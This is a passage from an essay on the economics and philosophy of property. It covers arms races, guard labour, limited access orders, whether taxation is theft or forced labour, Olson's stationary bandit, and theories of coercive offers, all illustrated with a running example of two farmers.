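The model clearly separates producing from fighting, since each unit of effort either grows a sack of grain or doesn't. But it does not separate defence from attack, because the same arms both guard and seize. Even if Ann only wants to keep what she grows and Ben would happily take it, the formula gives the same result. Each grows 50 sacks and eats 50, and by the output test, her spears are as much a waste as his. We can call Ann the defender only if we say that the grain was hers.

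We can identify the attacker as whoever ends up with more than he grew only if we assume that grain belongs to the person who grew it, which is a claim about title. Suppose Ann becomes four times as productive, so that each unit of her farming yields four sacks. She now gives up more grain for each unit she spends on arms, so she spends only about 42 units on them, while Ben spends about 83. She grows 233 sacks and keeps 83. Ben grows 17 and ends up with 167, which is more than the 100 he could have grown in a world without arms, so under that assumption he looks like a plunderer.

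This result reverses the usual expectation that productive people earn more. Skaperdas compares it to the way poorer peoples from Central Asia repeatedly conquered rich farming societies. He also cites the economist Francisco Gonzalez, who found conditions under which people would refuse a better technology, even if it were free, because it would weaken them against their rivals. But Skaperdas warns that some productive societies have also been powerful.

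Hirshleifer described a related result, the "paradox of power", in which conflict narrows the gap between a richer side and a poorer one. If Ann has 100 units and Ben has 60, and they are again equally productive, each puts 40 units into arms by the same calculation. They harvest 80 sacks and get 40 each. Compared with a world without arms, Ann loses 60 sacks and Ben loses 20. An extra spear is worth as much to Ben as to Ann, however little he started with, so he matches her arms and puts less into farming.

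The paradox has limits. In this example, Ben can no longer match Ann once he has less than a third of her resources. Skaperdas notes that the richer side does gain power if people dislike risk or if the two sides produce different goods that go together. Cruz and Torrens (2019) find in *The paradox of power revisited* that the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups.

Law and custom can reduce the waste. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) analyse a version in which part of the parties' income is secure. If each farmer is guaranteed 50 of the 200 sacks and they contest only the other 100, each spends 25 on arms and ends up with 75. A custom of splitting the contested grain equally, regardless of arms, would leave each with 100. In their model, however, such a custom is stable only if fighting would destroy at least half of what is in dispute.

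When property is insecure, even trade between willing partners can make a country poorer. Suppose two groups contest some oil land, and foreigners begin to pay slightly more for oil than it fetched at home. The country gains a little from exporting the oil, but the groups now have more reason to fight over the land, and the extra arms can cost more than the trade brings in. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite evidence from Colombia, where a 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 led to an additional 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality.

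### Counting the guards

Skaperdas and Vaidya report that world military spending passed $2 trillion in 2023, or about 2.3% of world output. By comparison, estimates of the loss from trade restrictions range from 0.01% to 0.2% of national output. The figures are not quite comparable, because military spending may prevent something worse, and a country that disarmed alone would not simply recover what it had been spending.

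*Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) uses a broader measure, counting people instead of money. It adds up everyone whose role is to enforce claims rather than to produce, including police, private guards, soldiers, arms makers, court and prison staff, and workplace supervisors. It also counts prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that the threat of prison deters thieves and the threat of unemployment disciplines workers.

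Bowles and Jayadev estimate that roughly one in five American employees did guard labour in 2002, not counting prisoners and the unemployed. They also compared 17 rich countries, this time including prisoners and the unemployed but leaving out police and private guards. The share ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States, and more unequal countries had much more guard labour. They caution that this doesn't show that inequality causes guard labour, and that the Swiss may do more of their enforcement informally, for example by complaining to a noisy neighbour instead of calling the police.

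According to the Santa Fe Institute, they reported in 2014 that the American share had risen fivefold since 1890. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) finds an increase from 19.5% of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Its definition covers occupations devoted to getting work out of other people, so we can't simply add its figures to the earlier series.

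Much depends on how supervisors, who made up 11.7% of the American labour force in 1979, are classified. A foreman who catches people idling may spend the next hour fixing a machine. Bowles and Jayadev also describe how American trucking companies installed trip recorders in the 1980s to monitor their drivers' speed and breaks. The recorders served only to enforce the companies' wishes, but they saved resources because drivers slowed down, which made the trucks cheaper to run. Bowles and Jayadev call guard labour unproductive in the sense that it doesn't directly make goods, but they say it may still be necessary.

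### Peace bought with privileges

Douglass North, John Joseph Wallis and Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to whole societies in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). They begin with several armed groups, none able to disarm the rest, rather than with a single ruler like Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit". The groups' leaders make peace by recognising one another's privileges, such as a monopoly on a trade or the right to collect rent from land. Each leader then has a reason to keep the peace, because war would endanger his privileges.

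In what North, Wallis and Weingast call a limited access order, only members of the ruling coalition and their clients can form organisations that the state will support. In an open access order, anyone who meets the same impersonal conditions can start a company or a political party, and competition makes privileges hard to keep.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that only she may sell salt in the valley and only he may sell iron. The monopolies discourage some useful trade, so total output is 160 sacks rather than 200, but neither farmer spends anything on arms. If they share the output equally, each gets 80, compared with 50 when they were armed. Krueger would see a waste of 40 sacks compared with free trade, but the monopolies add 60 sacks compared with the armed standoff. The output test therefore needs a baseline, just as the consent test does. Abolishing both monopolies will raise output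 to 200 if the peace holds, but lower it to 100 if Ann and Ben take up arms again.

This is a serious argument for tolerating some privileges, but it is easy to abuse. A ruler can claim that his cousin's salt monopoly keeps the peace, and outsiders who see a monopoly and no war can't tell whether he is right. Limited access orders also include most states from ancient Mesopotamia to the present, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Its account of how countries stop being limited access orders relies mainly on Britain, France and the United States.

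Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a simpler division in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), between extractive and inclusive economic institutions. Extractive institutions take income and wealth from one part of society to benefit another. Inclusive ones give people in general secure property, impartial law and the freedom to choose an occupation or start a business. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a narrow group with political power tends to write extractive rules and use the proceeds to stay in power. Such a country may grow for a while, as the Soviet Union did by moving people from farms into factories. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the growth to stop eventually, because the rulers block innovations that threaten their power.

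Seventeenth-century Barbados shows why Acemoglu and Robinson ask *whose* property is secure. The planters' property was very secure, but it included most of the island's people. Sugar also made Barbados extremely profitable, so its institutions might have seemed successful if judged only by output. Acemoglu and Robinson classify them as extractive because of what the planters took from the people they enslaved. That reason concerns title and consent, and it would hold even if the sugar boom had never ended.

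The best-known evidence for their view comes from a paper they wrote with Simon Johnson in 2001. They argued that colonial powers set up extractive institutions where early European settlers died in large numbers, while settlers who survived brought institutions that protected property. They also argued that these differences persisted and explain much of the gap in incomes today. David Albouy objected that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample had death rates taken from other countries, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson defended their results. Edward Glaeser and several colleagues pointed out that settlers also brought education, which could explain the later growth. Jeffrey Sachs thought the theory gave too little weight to geography and disease.

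China has grown quickly for decades under one-party rule. Acemoglu and Robinson predicted that this growth would run out unless its politics changed, but they gave no date, so the prediction is difficult to test. The theory also becomes circular if economists call a country's institutions extractive because the country is poor, and then explain its poverty by those institutions.

### Thefts, failures, patents and lawsuits

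Some thefts increase total wealth, as when a thief sows grain that the farmer would have left to rot. Suppose Ben takes an old plough from Ann's shed, and taking it uses up no time or tools. The plough was worth 2 sacks of grain to Ann and adds 20 to Ben's harvest, so total wealth rises by 18 sacks.

Economists have two good replies. Ben could have offered Ann 10 sacks for the plough, which would have produced the same gain and shown that she valued it less than he did. And if farmers learn that neighbours may take their tools, they will start buying locks, as Tullock argued. These replies give a society reasons to forbid this kind of taking. They are less useful for judging Ben if Ann never notices and nobody else finds out, though most people would still say that he took something of hers. A writer in Mises Daily likewise objects that the economist Steven Landsburg, who wanted the government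 to help provide anti-theft devices, discusses the protection of property without any notion of a right to own it.

An honest business can also destroy wealth. Carla spends 200 sacks of savings planting vines on a frosty slope, and every vine dies. Everyone she dealt with agreed to the terms, yet she reduced the valley's wealth by eight times the 25 sacks lost through the thief and the watchful farmer. Judging her by what she reasonably expected would excuse bad luck but not foolishness. *The substance of entrepreneurship and the entrepreneurship of substances* adds "erroneous" and "superfluous" enterprise to Baumol's types, which at least separates the vineyard from the burglary. The clearest difference between them is that Carla wasted her own savings, but the output test was supposed to work without relying on ownership.

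Patents are difficult for a different reason. A patent holder uses the law to stop other people from making something with their own materials, much as the French mill owners used customs officers. Suppose a medicine would be worth 1,000 sacks to patients and would cost 150 to develop. Without a patent, copyists might undercut the inventor so badly that nobody would develop it. With one, the valley gains 850 sacks, less whatever is lost because some patients can't afford the price. If five laboratories race for the patent and each spends 150, the 850 falls to 250, and only one gets it. The race may still bring the medicine sooner or make success more likely. Whether the extra 600 sacks went on research or on rent-seeking depends on the size of those benefits, which even the laboratories may not know.

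Lawsuits resemble the contest between Ann and Ben, except that the two sides spend on lawyers instead of spears. Skaperdas and Vaidya classify litigation as conflict because each side spends money to defeat the other's efforts, but they add that it can help a court discover the truth, which usually benefits other people too. If Ann and Ben both claim a field worth 200 sacks, and the judge is swayed only by how much each spends, each will spend 50 sacks on lawyers and win half the time.

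Now suppose the court recognises valid claims well enough for the rightful owner to win nine times in ten when both sides spend the same. Under Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula for unequal contests, each side will spend only 18 sacks, because extra lawyers make less difference, and total spending will fall from 100 to 36. But a court that favoured the taller claimant nine times in ten would reduce spending by the same amount. An economist could still prefer a rule that favours whoever drained the field, since it would encourage drainage. If neither Ann nor Ben has improved the field, that rule doesn't help the judge decide which of them owns it.

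## Is taxation expropriation?

In most countries, taxpayers must pay the salaries of the judge who hears Ann and Ben's case and the sheriff who carries out the verdict. If a tax is expropriation, then the people who protect property from expropriation are themselves paid through it. We could respond by treating the tax as the price of a service, by accepting that it takes what belongs to the taxpayer and asking whether anything excuses that, or by denying that the money was the taxpayer's in the first place.

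### Bastiat's purchase

*Taxation and Legal Plunder in the Thought of Frédéric Bastiat* (Meredith, 2009) explains that Bastiat thought a tax was an exchange. In his view, a man who pays an official a hundred sous for a useful service is like one who pays a shoemaker for shoes, but if the official gives him nothing in return, he might as well have given the money to a thief. Bastiat therefore rejected both the view of some contemporaries that taxes enriched a country because officials spent the money, and Say's view that the money was lost to everybody once the government had consumed it.

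However, as Bastiat admitted, a taxpayer can't refuse the state's services. He thought two services exchanged freely were equal in value because each side could have refused the other's but accepted it. Without that freedom, nobody learns what the service is worth to the taxpayer. If the state charged each citizen what its services were worth, he wrote, there would be no point in taking those services out of private hands. He complained that Catholics had to pay for rabbis and Jews for priests. He also didn't expect voters to secure fair terms, because they kept electing officials to set limits on officials. He compared them to Molière's would-be gentleman, who relied on his tailor to decide how many suits he needed.

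His second principle, the one behind *The Law*, was therefore that force is legitimate only in defence of people and their property. A government may tax to pay for police, courts and soldiers, and to look after things that no private person owns, such as rivers and public roads. If 10 of the farmer's 30 sacks pay for a sheriff who is worth the money, those 10 are a fair price. The 20 that go to the French mill as a subsidy are plunder. Bastiat also counted tax-funded poor relief as plunder, although in 1848 he accepted some public help "for urgent cases" without saying how it fitted his principles.

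Meredith is sympathetic to Bastiat but finds a gap in his argument. My right to throw an intruder out of my house lets me hire a guard to do it, but it doesn't obviously let the guard claim a monopoly on guarding the whole street and charge everyone for it. A Mafia gang that actually keeps rival gangs away from the shops, and leaves the shopkeepers alone once they pay, seems to satisfy both of Bastiat's principles.

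Say was more willing than Bastiat to admit that taxation violates property. He held that even taxes to which the nation consents do so, but he called only those beyond the minimum that society needs to survive "plunder". Meredith thinks Bastiat would have denied that the minimum violates property, because it upholds property. It may uphold property in general, but a farmer who has attacked nobody still loses grain by force, and Bastiat never explained how taking it counts as defence.

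### Nozick's forced labour

Nozick attacked taxes on earnings, which he called "on a par with forced labor". Suppose the farmer works 2,000 hours a year to grow 100 sacks, or 20 hours for each sack. His argument then runs like this:

1. Making the farmer work 600 hours for other people's purposes would be forced labour.
2. A tax of 30 sacks takes what he produced in 600 hours.
3. Taking the product of those hours is morally equivalent to taking the hours.

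Essential Scholars (2023) points out that Nozick needed only the claim that taxing someone is morally equivalent to conscripting them, not that the two situations are identical. He supported this claim with a comparison that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reprints. In one illustration, Ann and Ben each need 70 sacks of grain to live. Ben stops working once he has them, after 1,400 hours. Ann works another 600 hours to earn 30 more sacks for things she wants. Few people would force Ben to give up his free time to work for the poor. Nozick asks why it should be any better to take Ann's extra grain for the same purpose.

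Nozick concluded that people who take the results of your work, and so decide what it is for, become "a part-owner of you". Cohen (2009) opens his discussion in *Self-ownership* with that passage. The good that the grain might do makes no difference to Nozick. He thought a person may sensibly accept a loss for a larger gain to herself, but nobody may impose a loss on her for a larger gain to someone else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*).

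One objection to calling taxes forced labour is that nobody made Ann work. A conscript who sits by the river instead of serving is arrested, but Ann can sit there with Ben, grow no grain, and owe no tax on it. Dorf on Law's *Unforced Errors* (2014) argues that she is forced only when she has to share the proceeds, so the complaint is that the state took her grain. Calling taxes forced labour would then add nothing to calling them theft.

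Dorf on Law concedes that a tax might force some people to work longer. This fits Ben better than Ann. Under a 30% tax on all grain, he must grow 100 sacks to keep the 70 he needs, so he loses his 600 hours by the river. But the government can fix that by exempting the first 70 sacks, and Ann, whose case was supposed to be the persuasive one, would still pay.

The Mises Institute's *Taxation and Forced Labor* describes Moore's defense of Nozick's argument. A person could avoid income tax by earning less, but Moore asks what right the government has to make her choose. That's a fair question, but the farmer could ask the same of his landlord, who makes him choose between paying 30 sacks and leaving. The farmer also spends 600 hours a year working for somebody else, so the hours don't distinguish tax from rent. Nozick would answer that the field belongs to the landlord and that the farmer agreed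 to the lease, which means his argument has to rely on the landlord's title to the field. Verdict's *Freedom, Taxes, and Forced Labor* (2014) remarks that the charge of theft oddly recalls the old Marxist argument that property is theft.

Nozick's argument also does not cover income that nobody worked for. A tax on the landlord's rent or on the field he inherited takes none of his working hours. Salsman reports that Nozick later amended his view and endorsed inheritance taxes, although Nozick said in 2001 that rumours of his departure from libertarianism were "much exaggerated".

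Rothbard called taxation theft, on a "grand and colossal scale". In *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, Wendt (2023) thinks this overstates a reasonable complaint, because taxes come on a known date under a known rule, while a burglary is a shock and sometimes a trauma. He finds it more plausible that a tax infringes property rights, which is wrong unless something more important outweighs it. For example, a hiker may break into a mountain cabin to survive a storm, though she then owes the owner compensation. A tax could likewise be a taking and still be permissible. But Wendt accepts even this charge only against excessive taxes, because a tax is a taking only if the taxpayer already owned what is taken.

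### Murphy and Nagel on pre-tax income

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny that people own their pre-tax income in any sense that counts against taxing it. They argue that markets depend on government, and government depends on taxes. Without a legal system there would be no money, banks, companies or patents, and hardly any of today's incomes. They conclude that it is "logically impossible" for people to be entitled to all of their pre-tax income, because that income would not exist if nobody paid tax.

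An engineer whose payslip shows $5,000 for the month and $1,500 in tax may feel that the government took $1,500 of her money. Murphy and Nagel would say that the $5,000 is only a step in a calculation. She has never lived in a country where she could earn $5,000 and pay no tax, and if nobody paid, her employer might not exist. They don't conclude that every tax is fair, but they want us to judge the rules of property and tax together, by their results and by what they do to people, instead of asking how far a tax departs from what people had "before" it.

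Wendt finds two arguments here. The first is that the engineer owes the state a fee because it made her income possible. On this argument, the $5,000 was hers, but the state has a reason to take some of it. The second, which he thinks is stronger, is that tax law helps to define what she owns, just as contract law does, so there is no earlier holding for the tax to reduce. This has to be a claim about moral ownership, since everybody agrees that she legally owns only what is left after tax. Wendt supports it by pointing out how much would be unsettled without conventions. Nature doesn't determine how far the farmer's ownership extends below his field, or how much smoke a mill may send across it. Once a useful convention settles such matters, people have a moral reason to respect it, even if they would have chosen a different one.

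But needing a state doesn't tell us how much the state may take. A surgeon who saves the engineer's life makes all of the engineer's later income possible. The surgeon may charge for the operation, but she may not take whatever share of that income she likes. Murphy and Nagel could reply that surgeon and patient already have rights under the law, whereas the state is deciding what the rights are. That's true, but the state also depends on people who grow and make things, since it would have no revenue without them. If the farmer has no claim to all his grain because he needs the state, then by the same reasoning the state would seem to have no claim to all its revenue because it needs the farmer. Their need for each other therefore doesn't settle how much each should get.

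The Mises Review adds that Murphy and Nagel accept that individual rights require some private property. If rights do require it, a government may not tax that amount away. Murphy and Nagel's best answer is that people have a right to rules that leave them enough, rather than a right to these particular sacks. This answer saves their claim about pre-tax income, but it also limits what the state may take.

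Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, instead requires that a government be able to justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. A law's benefits to each person must outweigh its burdens, including the coercion itself. So even if property needs a state, the state must still justify the shares it sets. Gaus thinks many kinds of liberal state could meet this requirement, from small ones to fairly egalitarian ones, but that it favours the small ones.

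Gaus's case for small states depends partly on the claim that higher taxes involve more coercion, which isn't obvious. Wilkinson, cited in the Mises Wire, objects that a mugger who robs five people doesn't coerce them more if their wallets are full. Gaus answers that more people evade taxes as rates rise, so the state has to hunt down and punish more of them. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* replies that the evidence is mixed, and that some cross-country studies find less evasion where taxes are higher.

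The same critique uses an argument from Cohen. Suppose one man owns a town house and a country house, and another is homeless. A state that protects both houses threatens the homeless man twice, once for each house. A state that transfers the town house to him also makes two threats, one against the owner if he won't hand it over and one against the homeless man if he tries to take the country house as well. Gaus's demand for justification still stands, but it applies to the laws that protect the houses as much as to the tax.

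Wendt sets another kind of limit, based on the purpose of property, which is to let owners control things. If the rocks in my garden are mine, a statue I carve from them should be mine too, whatever the law says. A government that confiscates the statue, or whose taxes leave owners with hardly any control, infringes a right that doesn't come entirely from convention. But the limit isn't exact. If the defensible tax systems would take anything from 10 to 40 of the farmer's sacks, a tax of 60 takes at least 20 too many, but we can't say how many sacks between 60 and 90 he should have kept.

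### Who pays the sheriff?

Now suppose that the valley takes 30 sacks from every farmer and spends them all on the sheriff, who guards the rest.

Anarchists accept that taxation is expropriation and deny that it is necessary. The nineteenth-century American writer Lysander Spooner held that taking a man's money without his consent is robbery, even when millions of people do it together and call themselves a government. Modern anarchists would let private firms sell protection and arbitration to subscribers. But patrols deter raiders from the entire valley, so Ben can keep his 30 sacks and be just as well protected without subscribing.

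One critic, Edwards, argues that Ben is the real thief because he takes a benefit without paying, and that the state may therefore tax him. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* (Feser 2000) gives a sympathetic account of Rothbard's and Nozick's arguments. In a reply to Edwards, Feser says this wouldn't justify taxing the people who had paid willingly. He adds that taxes may still be theft even if a service is hard to fund without them. He is right, but this leaves the valley without patrols.

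This problem is more serious in larger groups. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, notes that bands of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers normally keep the peace by agreement, since each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, each person bears the full burden of his contribution but gets only about a millionth of the gain. Olson says nobody has ever found a large society that established order by agreement among its members.

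Defenders of a minimal state want only the sheriff. Feser reports that Nozick allowed whatever taxes this state required and condemned taxes for welfare, the arts or research. Yet the farmer works his 600 hours whether the grain goes to the sheriff or to the poor, and Feser suspects that Nozick's arguments, applied consistently, might rule out the sheriff too. *Taxation with Representation*, which discusses this dilemma, offers the answer that a minimal tax gives those who pay it more than it costs them. That holds for the farmer, who would harvest only 50 sacks among raiders and keeps 70 with a sheriff. But suppose Carla farms on top of a crag that no raider will climb. She would have 95 sacks without the sheriff and has 70 with him. Justifying her loss by her neighbours' larger gains would mean adding up gains and losses across different people, which Nozick forbade.

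Defenders of the minimal state might instead treat the tax as a permissible infringement, like the hiker's use of the cabin, because it rescues everyone from disorder. But then it is hard to justify taxing only for the sheriff. If the valley may take Carla's grain to save the farmer from raiders, it needs a reason not to take some to save Dan from starving. Raiders violate rights and hunger doesn't, but Carla, who has to pay, is equally innocent in both cases.

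An institutionalist avoids the puzzle by saying that the farmer owns only the 70 sacks the sheriff protects, and that the other 30 were never the farmer's in the relevant sense. *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* similarly argues that full moral ownership of a field rules out a just tax on it, but that several kinds of nearly full ownership do not. The institutionalist answer is the tidiest of the three, and it makes the sheriff easy to defend. But it would also justify a tax of 60 sacks for a palace, unless we add a standard like Gaus's or Wendt's. And an armed band that has collected 30 sacks every autumn for a century could also claim that those sacks were never the farmer's.

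### How a bandit becomes a government

Olson considered the band's case after reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and had no claim to rule it except his army. Most people apparently still preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose forces he defeated. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next gang will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who stays and keeps rivals out can tax next year's harvest too, so he has a reason to care about it.

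Suppose people work less when they keep less of the harvest, so a valley produces 100(1 − *t*) sacks when its ruler takes a fraction *t*. He then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) sacks.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler's revenue | Left for the farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 37.5% | 62.5 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |

The bandit's revenue peaks when he takes 50% of the harvest. If he cuts his demands from 90% to 50%, he nearly triples his income, and the farmers end up with 25 sacks instead of 1, even if he doesn't care about them. He will also build a bridge if his half of the extra grain exceeds the cost. A bridge that costs 10 sacks and adds 30 to the harvest brings him 15. He won't build one that costs 10 and adds 15, though it would benefit the valley, because he would get back only 7.5.

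Now let the ruler also earn a fifth of whatever is left after tax, perhaps because he owns a fifth of the farms. His income is

100*t*(1 − *t*) + 20(1 − *t*)².

A small increase in the rate now brings him 60 − 160*t* sacks per unit of increase, which falls to zero at *t* = 37.5%. At that rate he gets 23.4 sacks in tax and 7.8 from his farms, or 31.25 in all. At 50% he would get 25 in tax and 5 from his farms, or 30 in all. He taxes less out of pure selfishness, because his taxes now reduce his income from his own farms.

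Olson used this reasoning to compare dictators with democratic majorities, whose members both earn income and vote on taxes. In the example, the ruling group's best tax rate drops to zero once the group earns half of after-tax income. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), by Olson and the economist Martin McGuire, proves more generally that a majority with a large enough share of market income will redistribute nothing to itself.

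This depends on everyone paying the same rate. If the majority can tax only the minority, it gains nothing from the income the minority keeps, and its best rate goes back up to 50%. Small interest groups have reason to do even more harm. Olson calculated that a lobby whose members earn 1% of the country's income has reason to keep pushing for favours until the country loses a hundred dollars for each dollar the lobby gains.

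Whether a ruler taxes property or seizes it also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a team of oxen is worth 20 sacks and brings him 2 sacks a year in tax. If he expects to last fifteen years, he does better to leave the oxen alone and collect 30. If he expects to fall in five, he would collect only 10, so he takes the oxen. A ruler with no reason to think about the future behaves like a roving bandit again. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life.

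In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. This is a serious objection to Olson's account of history, since a ruler with other aims may starve the people he taxes. It matters less for distinguishing a tax from a robbery, because some rulers have behaved as Olson describes.

Suppose the band in the farmer's valley changes a little each year. It stops raiding at random and comes only after the harvest. It drives off other bands, then announces its rate in advance. It builds the bridge, buys some farms and lowers the rate to 37.5%. It appoints a judge and later lets the judge rule against it. Finally, it lets the farmers vote its leader out.

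The band was already providing services when it first drove off a rival, so services don't mark the point where robbery ended. The farmers' preference for the band doesn't mark it either, because a prisoner can prefer the milder of two jailers. Consent is a more promising marker, but it is never complete, because the farmers who lost the vote still have to pay.

Law makes more difference. A rate announced in advance lets the farmer plan, which is much of what Bentham wanted from property. But Olson points out that an autocrat can overrule any judge, so nobody can hold him to his promise not to confiscate. Until a judge can make the band return a sack, "what the farmer owes" means whatever the band is willing and able to collect. Once a judge has that power, someone other than the collector decides what is owed and can rule that the band took too much. The power to remove the leader similarly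 limits the band's control over the rate itself.

These seem to be the best candidates for a difference in kind, because they take decisions away from the people who profit from them. In practice they too vary in degree. Judges can be timid, and a majority can use its votes to tax an unpopular minority. A follower of Rothbard will say that the farmers are still being robbed, though they can now appeal, because the band never had a valid claim to the first sack. By that standard, the landlord's claim may be no more valid, because his deed could go back to a grant from the same band.

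## Bargains made under pressure

The farmer agreed to his lease, though not to his taxes. But if landlords own all the other fields in the valley, he agreed because he would otherwise have gone hungry. Nobody lied to him or threatened him with violence, so the lease passes the consent test if consent only means saying yes without force or fraud. Many people doubt that this is enough for consent.

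### A drowning man's bill

Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) shaped the modern discussion. Roughly, he held that one person coerces another by announcing that he will make the consequences of some action worse for her, provided that she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account leaves out direct force, which older writers had included. To exclude ordinary selling, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

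Suppose a man is drowning in a river, and a boatman proposes to pull him out for $10,000. Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline:

- If boatmen on this river usually row past, the man can expect to drown, so the boatman has made him an offer.
- If boatmen usually rescue people for nothing, the man can expect a free rescue, so the boatman is threatening to withhold it.
- If the boatman has a moral duty to rescue him, the proposal is a threat whatever boatmen usually do.

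Nozick classified a proposal as a threat or an offer by comparing it with what would normally happen or with what morally should happen. When these two baselines disagree, he used whichever the recipient would prefer. A slave whose owner proposes to skip a daily beating in return for some task has therefore received a threat, because the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all. Nozick also imagined an addict whose dealer normally charges $20 a dose and one day demands an unpleasant task as well. Morally, the dealer shouldn't supply the drug at all, but the addict would prefer the usual arrangement, and compared with that, the new demand is a threat.

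Preferences are a poor guide to coercion in ordinary commerce. Michael Gorr proposed using them in every case, but the encyclopedia's entry objects that most customers would prefer free electricity, so by his test a company that cut off people who didn't pay their bills would be coercing them.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relied on a moral baseline and added a second condition. A proposal is coercive only if it leaves someone worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that it threatens to violate her rights, and also leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition is needed because a wrongful threat may be trivial. The drowning man has no reasonable choice, so his case depends on what the boatman owes him. If the boatman owes him a rescue but may charge $50 for his trouble, $50 is a fair price, and he extracts the other $9,950 by threat. Bastiat also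 had to know the proper price before he could divide the tailor's 14 francs this way.

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, the philosopher David Zimmerman (1981) observes that socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether wages are coercive because both thought the answer would count for or against capitalism. He thinks a moral baseline makes the answer useless for that purpose, for the reason Cohen gave against Nozick. He also denies that coercion always involves a wrong. A donor who has supported a college for years may threaten to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be asking for something just, but he is still coercing it.

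### Ten sacks from a closed bridge

Zimmerman judges whether an offer is coercive by asking what the person making it has done to the other person's options. In his example, an employer offers a bare living to someone who is destitute on an island. The offer is better than destitution, but if the worker can't leave because the employer prevents anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the offer with what the worker could get on the mainland. If the offer is worse, he calls it coercive.

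A bargain between Ann and Ben shows how much such interference can be worth. With her field and his oxen, they can grow 100 sacks of grain together. Each also has a fallback, meaning what each gets if they make no agreement. Ann could grow 20 sacks by hand, and Ben could earn 20 by hiring out his oxen to a farmer across the river. Suppose they always split equally whatever exceeds their fallbacks. If Ann's fallback is *a* and Ben's is *b*, Ann receives

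*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2 = 50 + (*a* − *b*) / 2.

With fallbacks of 20 each, they get 50 each. If Ben can no longer reach the farmer across the river, his fallback drops to 0 and the amount left to split rises from 60 to 80. Ann then gets 20 + 40 = 60 sacks, and Ben gets 40. Ann can be polite throughout, and Ben still agrees freely in the sense that he would rather have 40 than nothing.

Whether Ann earned the extra 10 sacks or took them depends on how Ben lost his fallback.

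| How Ben lost his 20 sacks | Was Ann entitled to do it? |
|---|---|
| Ann burned the public bridge at night | No |
| Ann owns the bridge and stopped letting Ben cross | Yes, unless he has a right of way |
| Ann persuaded the council to ban hiring out oxen across the river | Yes in law, if she may lobby; Bastiat would say no in morality |
| Ann told Ben's customer about cheaper oxen in the next valley | Yes |
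| A flood washed the bridge away | Ann did nothing |

The split is 60 to 40 in every row, so we can't tell from the bargain alone whether she took anything. To tell, we have to know who was entitled to what before they bargained, which is the title question again.

We can't avoid the question by distinguishing people who improve their own fallbacks from people who damage someone else's, because damaging a fallback isn't always wrong. If Ann learns to grow beans and raises her fallback to 40, while Ben keeps his 20, she also gets 60 sacks and he gets 40, but few people would say that she took 10 sacks from him. When she tells his customer about cheaper oxen, she damages his fallback and still does nothing wrong, because he had no right to keep that customer. Every business that wins a sale from a competitor does something similar.

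Zimmerman has this problem too. His baseline is what the worker would have if the employer did not specially interfere, and he wanted to define it without referring to rights. This works well for the island, where the employer stops people building boats. In Ann's case, the baseline depends on whether telling a customer about a competitor counts as interference, and it is hard to see how to exclude it without saying that she was entitled to do it.

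Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises most philosophers since Nozick for paying too little attention to how one person gains power over another. For him, coercion is using the power to constrain people by force or the threat of force. A guard whom Ann posts on the bridge would then coerce Ben, but her tip to his customer would not. This sorts the two cases correctly without a baseline. But if she owns the bridge, the guard may be the sheriff, and Anderson counts law enforcement as coercion too. His account explains where the force behind her 10 sacks comes from, but it leaves open whether the sheriff should be protecting her claim to the bridge.

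The flood is difficult in another way, because Ann gains 10 sacks from it but did not cause it. Zimmerman would allow us to call this exploitation without calling it coercion. Joan McGregor, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, would call it coercion if Ben needed the grain to survive. She thinks a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence and of the power to influence whether something very bad happens to him, no matter who created the situation. By the title test, however, Ann took nothing of Ben's unless he had some claim to keep his old share when the river rose.

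The output test does not help us judge the 10 sacks, because the harvest is 100 either way. The test counts only what Ann spends to get the sacks, such as the cost of lobbying the council.

### Ninety-five economists and the minimum wage

In October 2006 the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, published a statement, signed by 659 economists, that called for a higher federal minimum wage. Daniel Klein, an economist who opposes the minimum wage, wanted to know whether the signatories thought the law was coercive. He and Stewart Dompe sent a questionnaire to 644 of them, and 95 took part. Klein and Dompe reported the results in *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage* (2007), published in Econ Journal Watch, which Klein edits. Very few respondents simply accepted that the law was coercive, and more than half said that it was not coercive in any significant sense.

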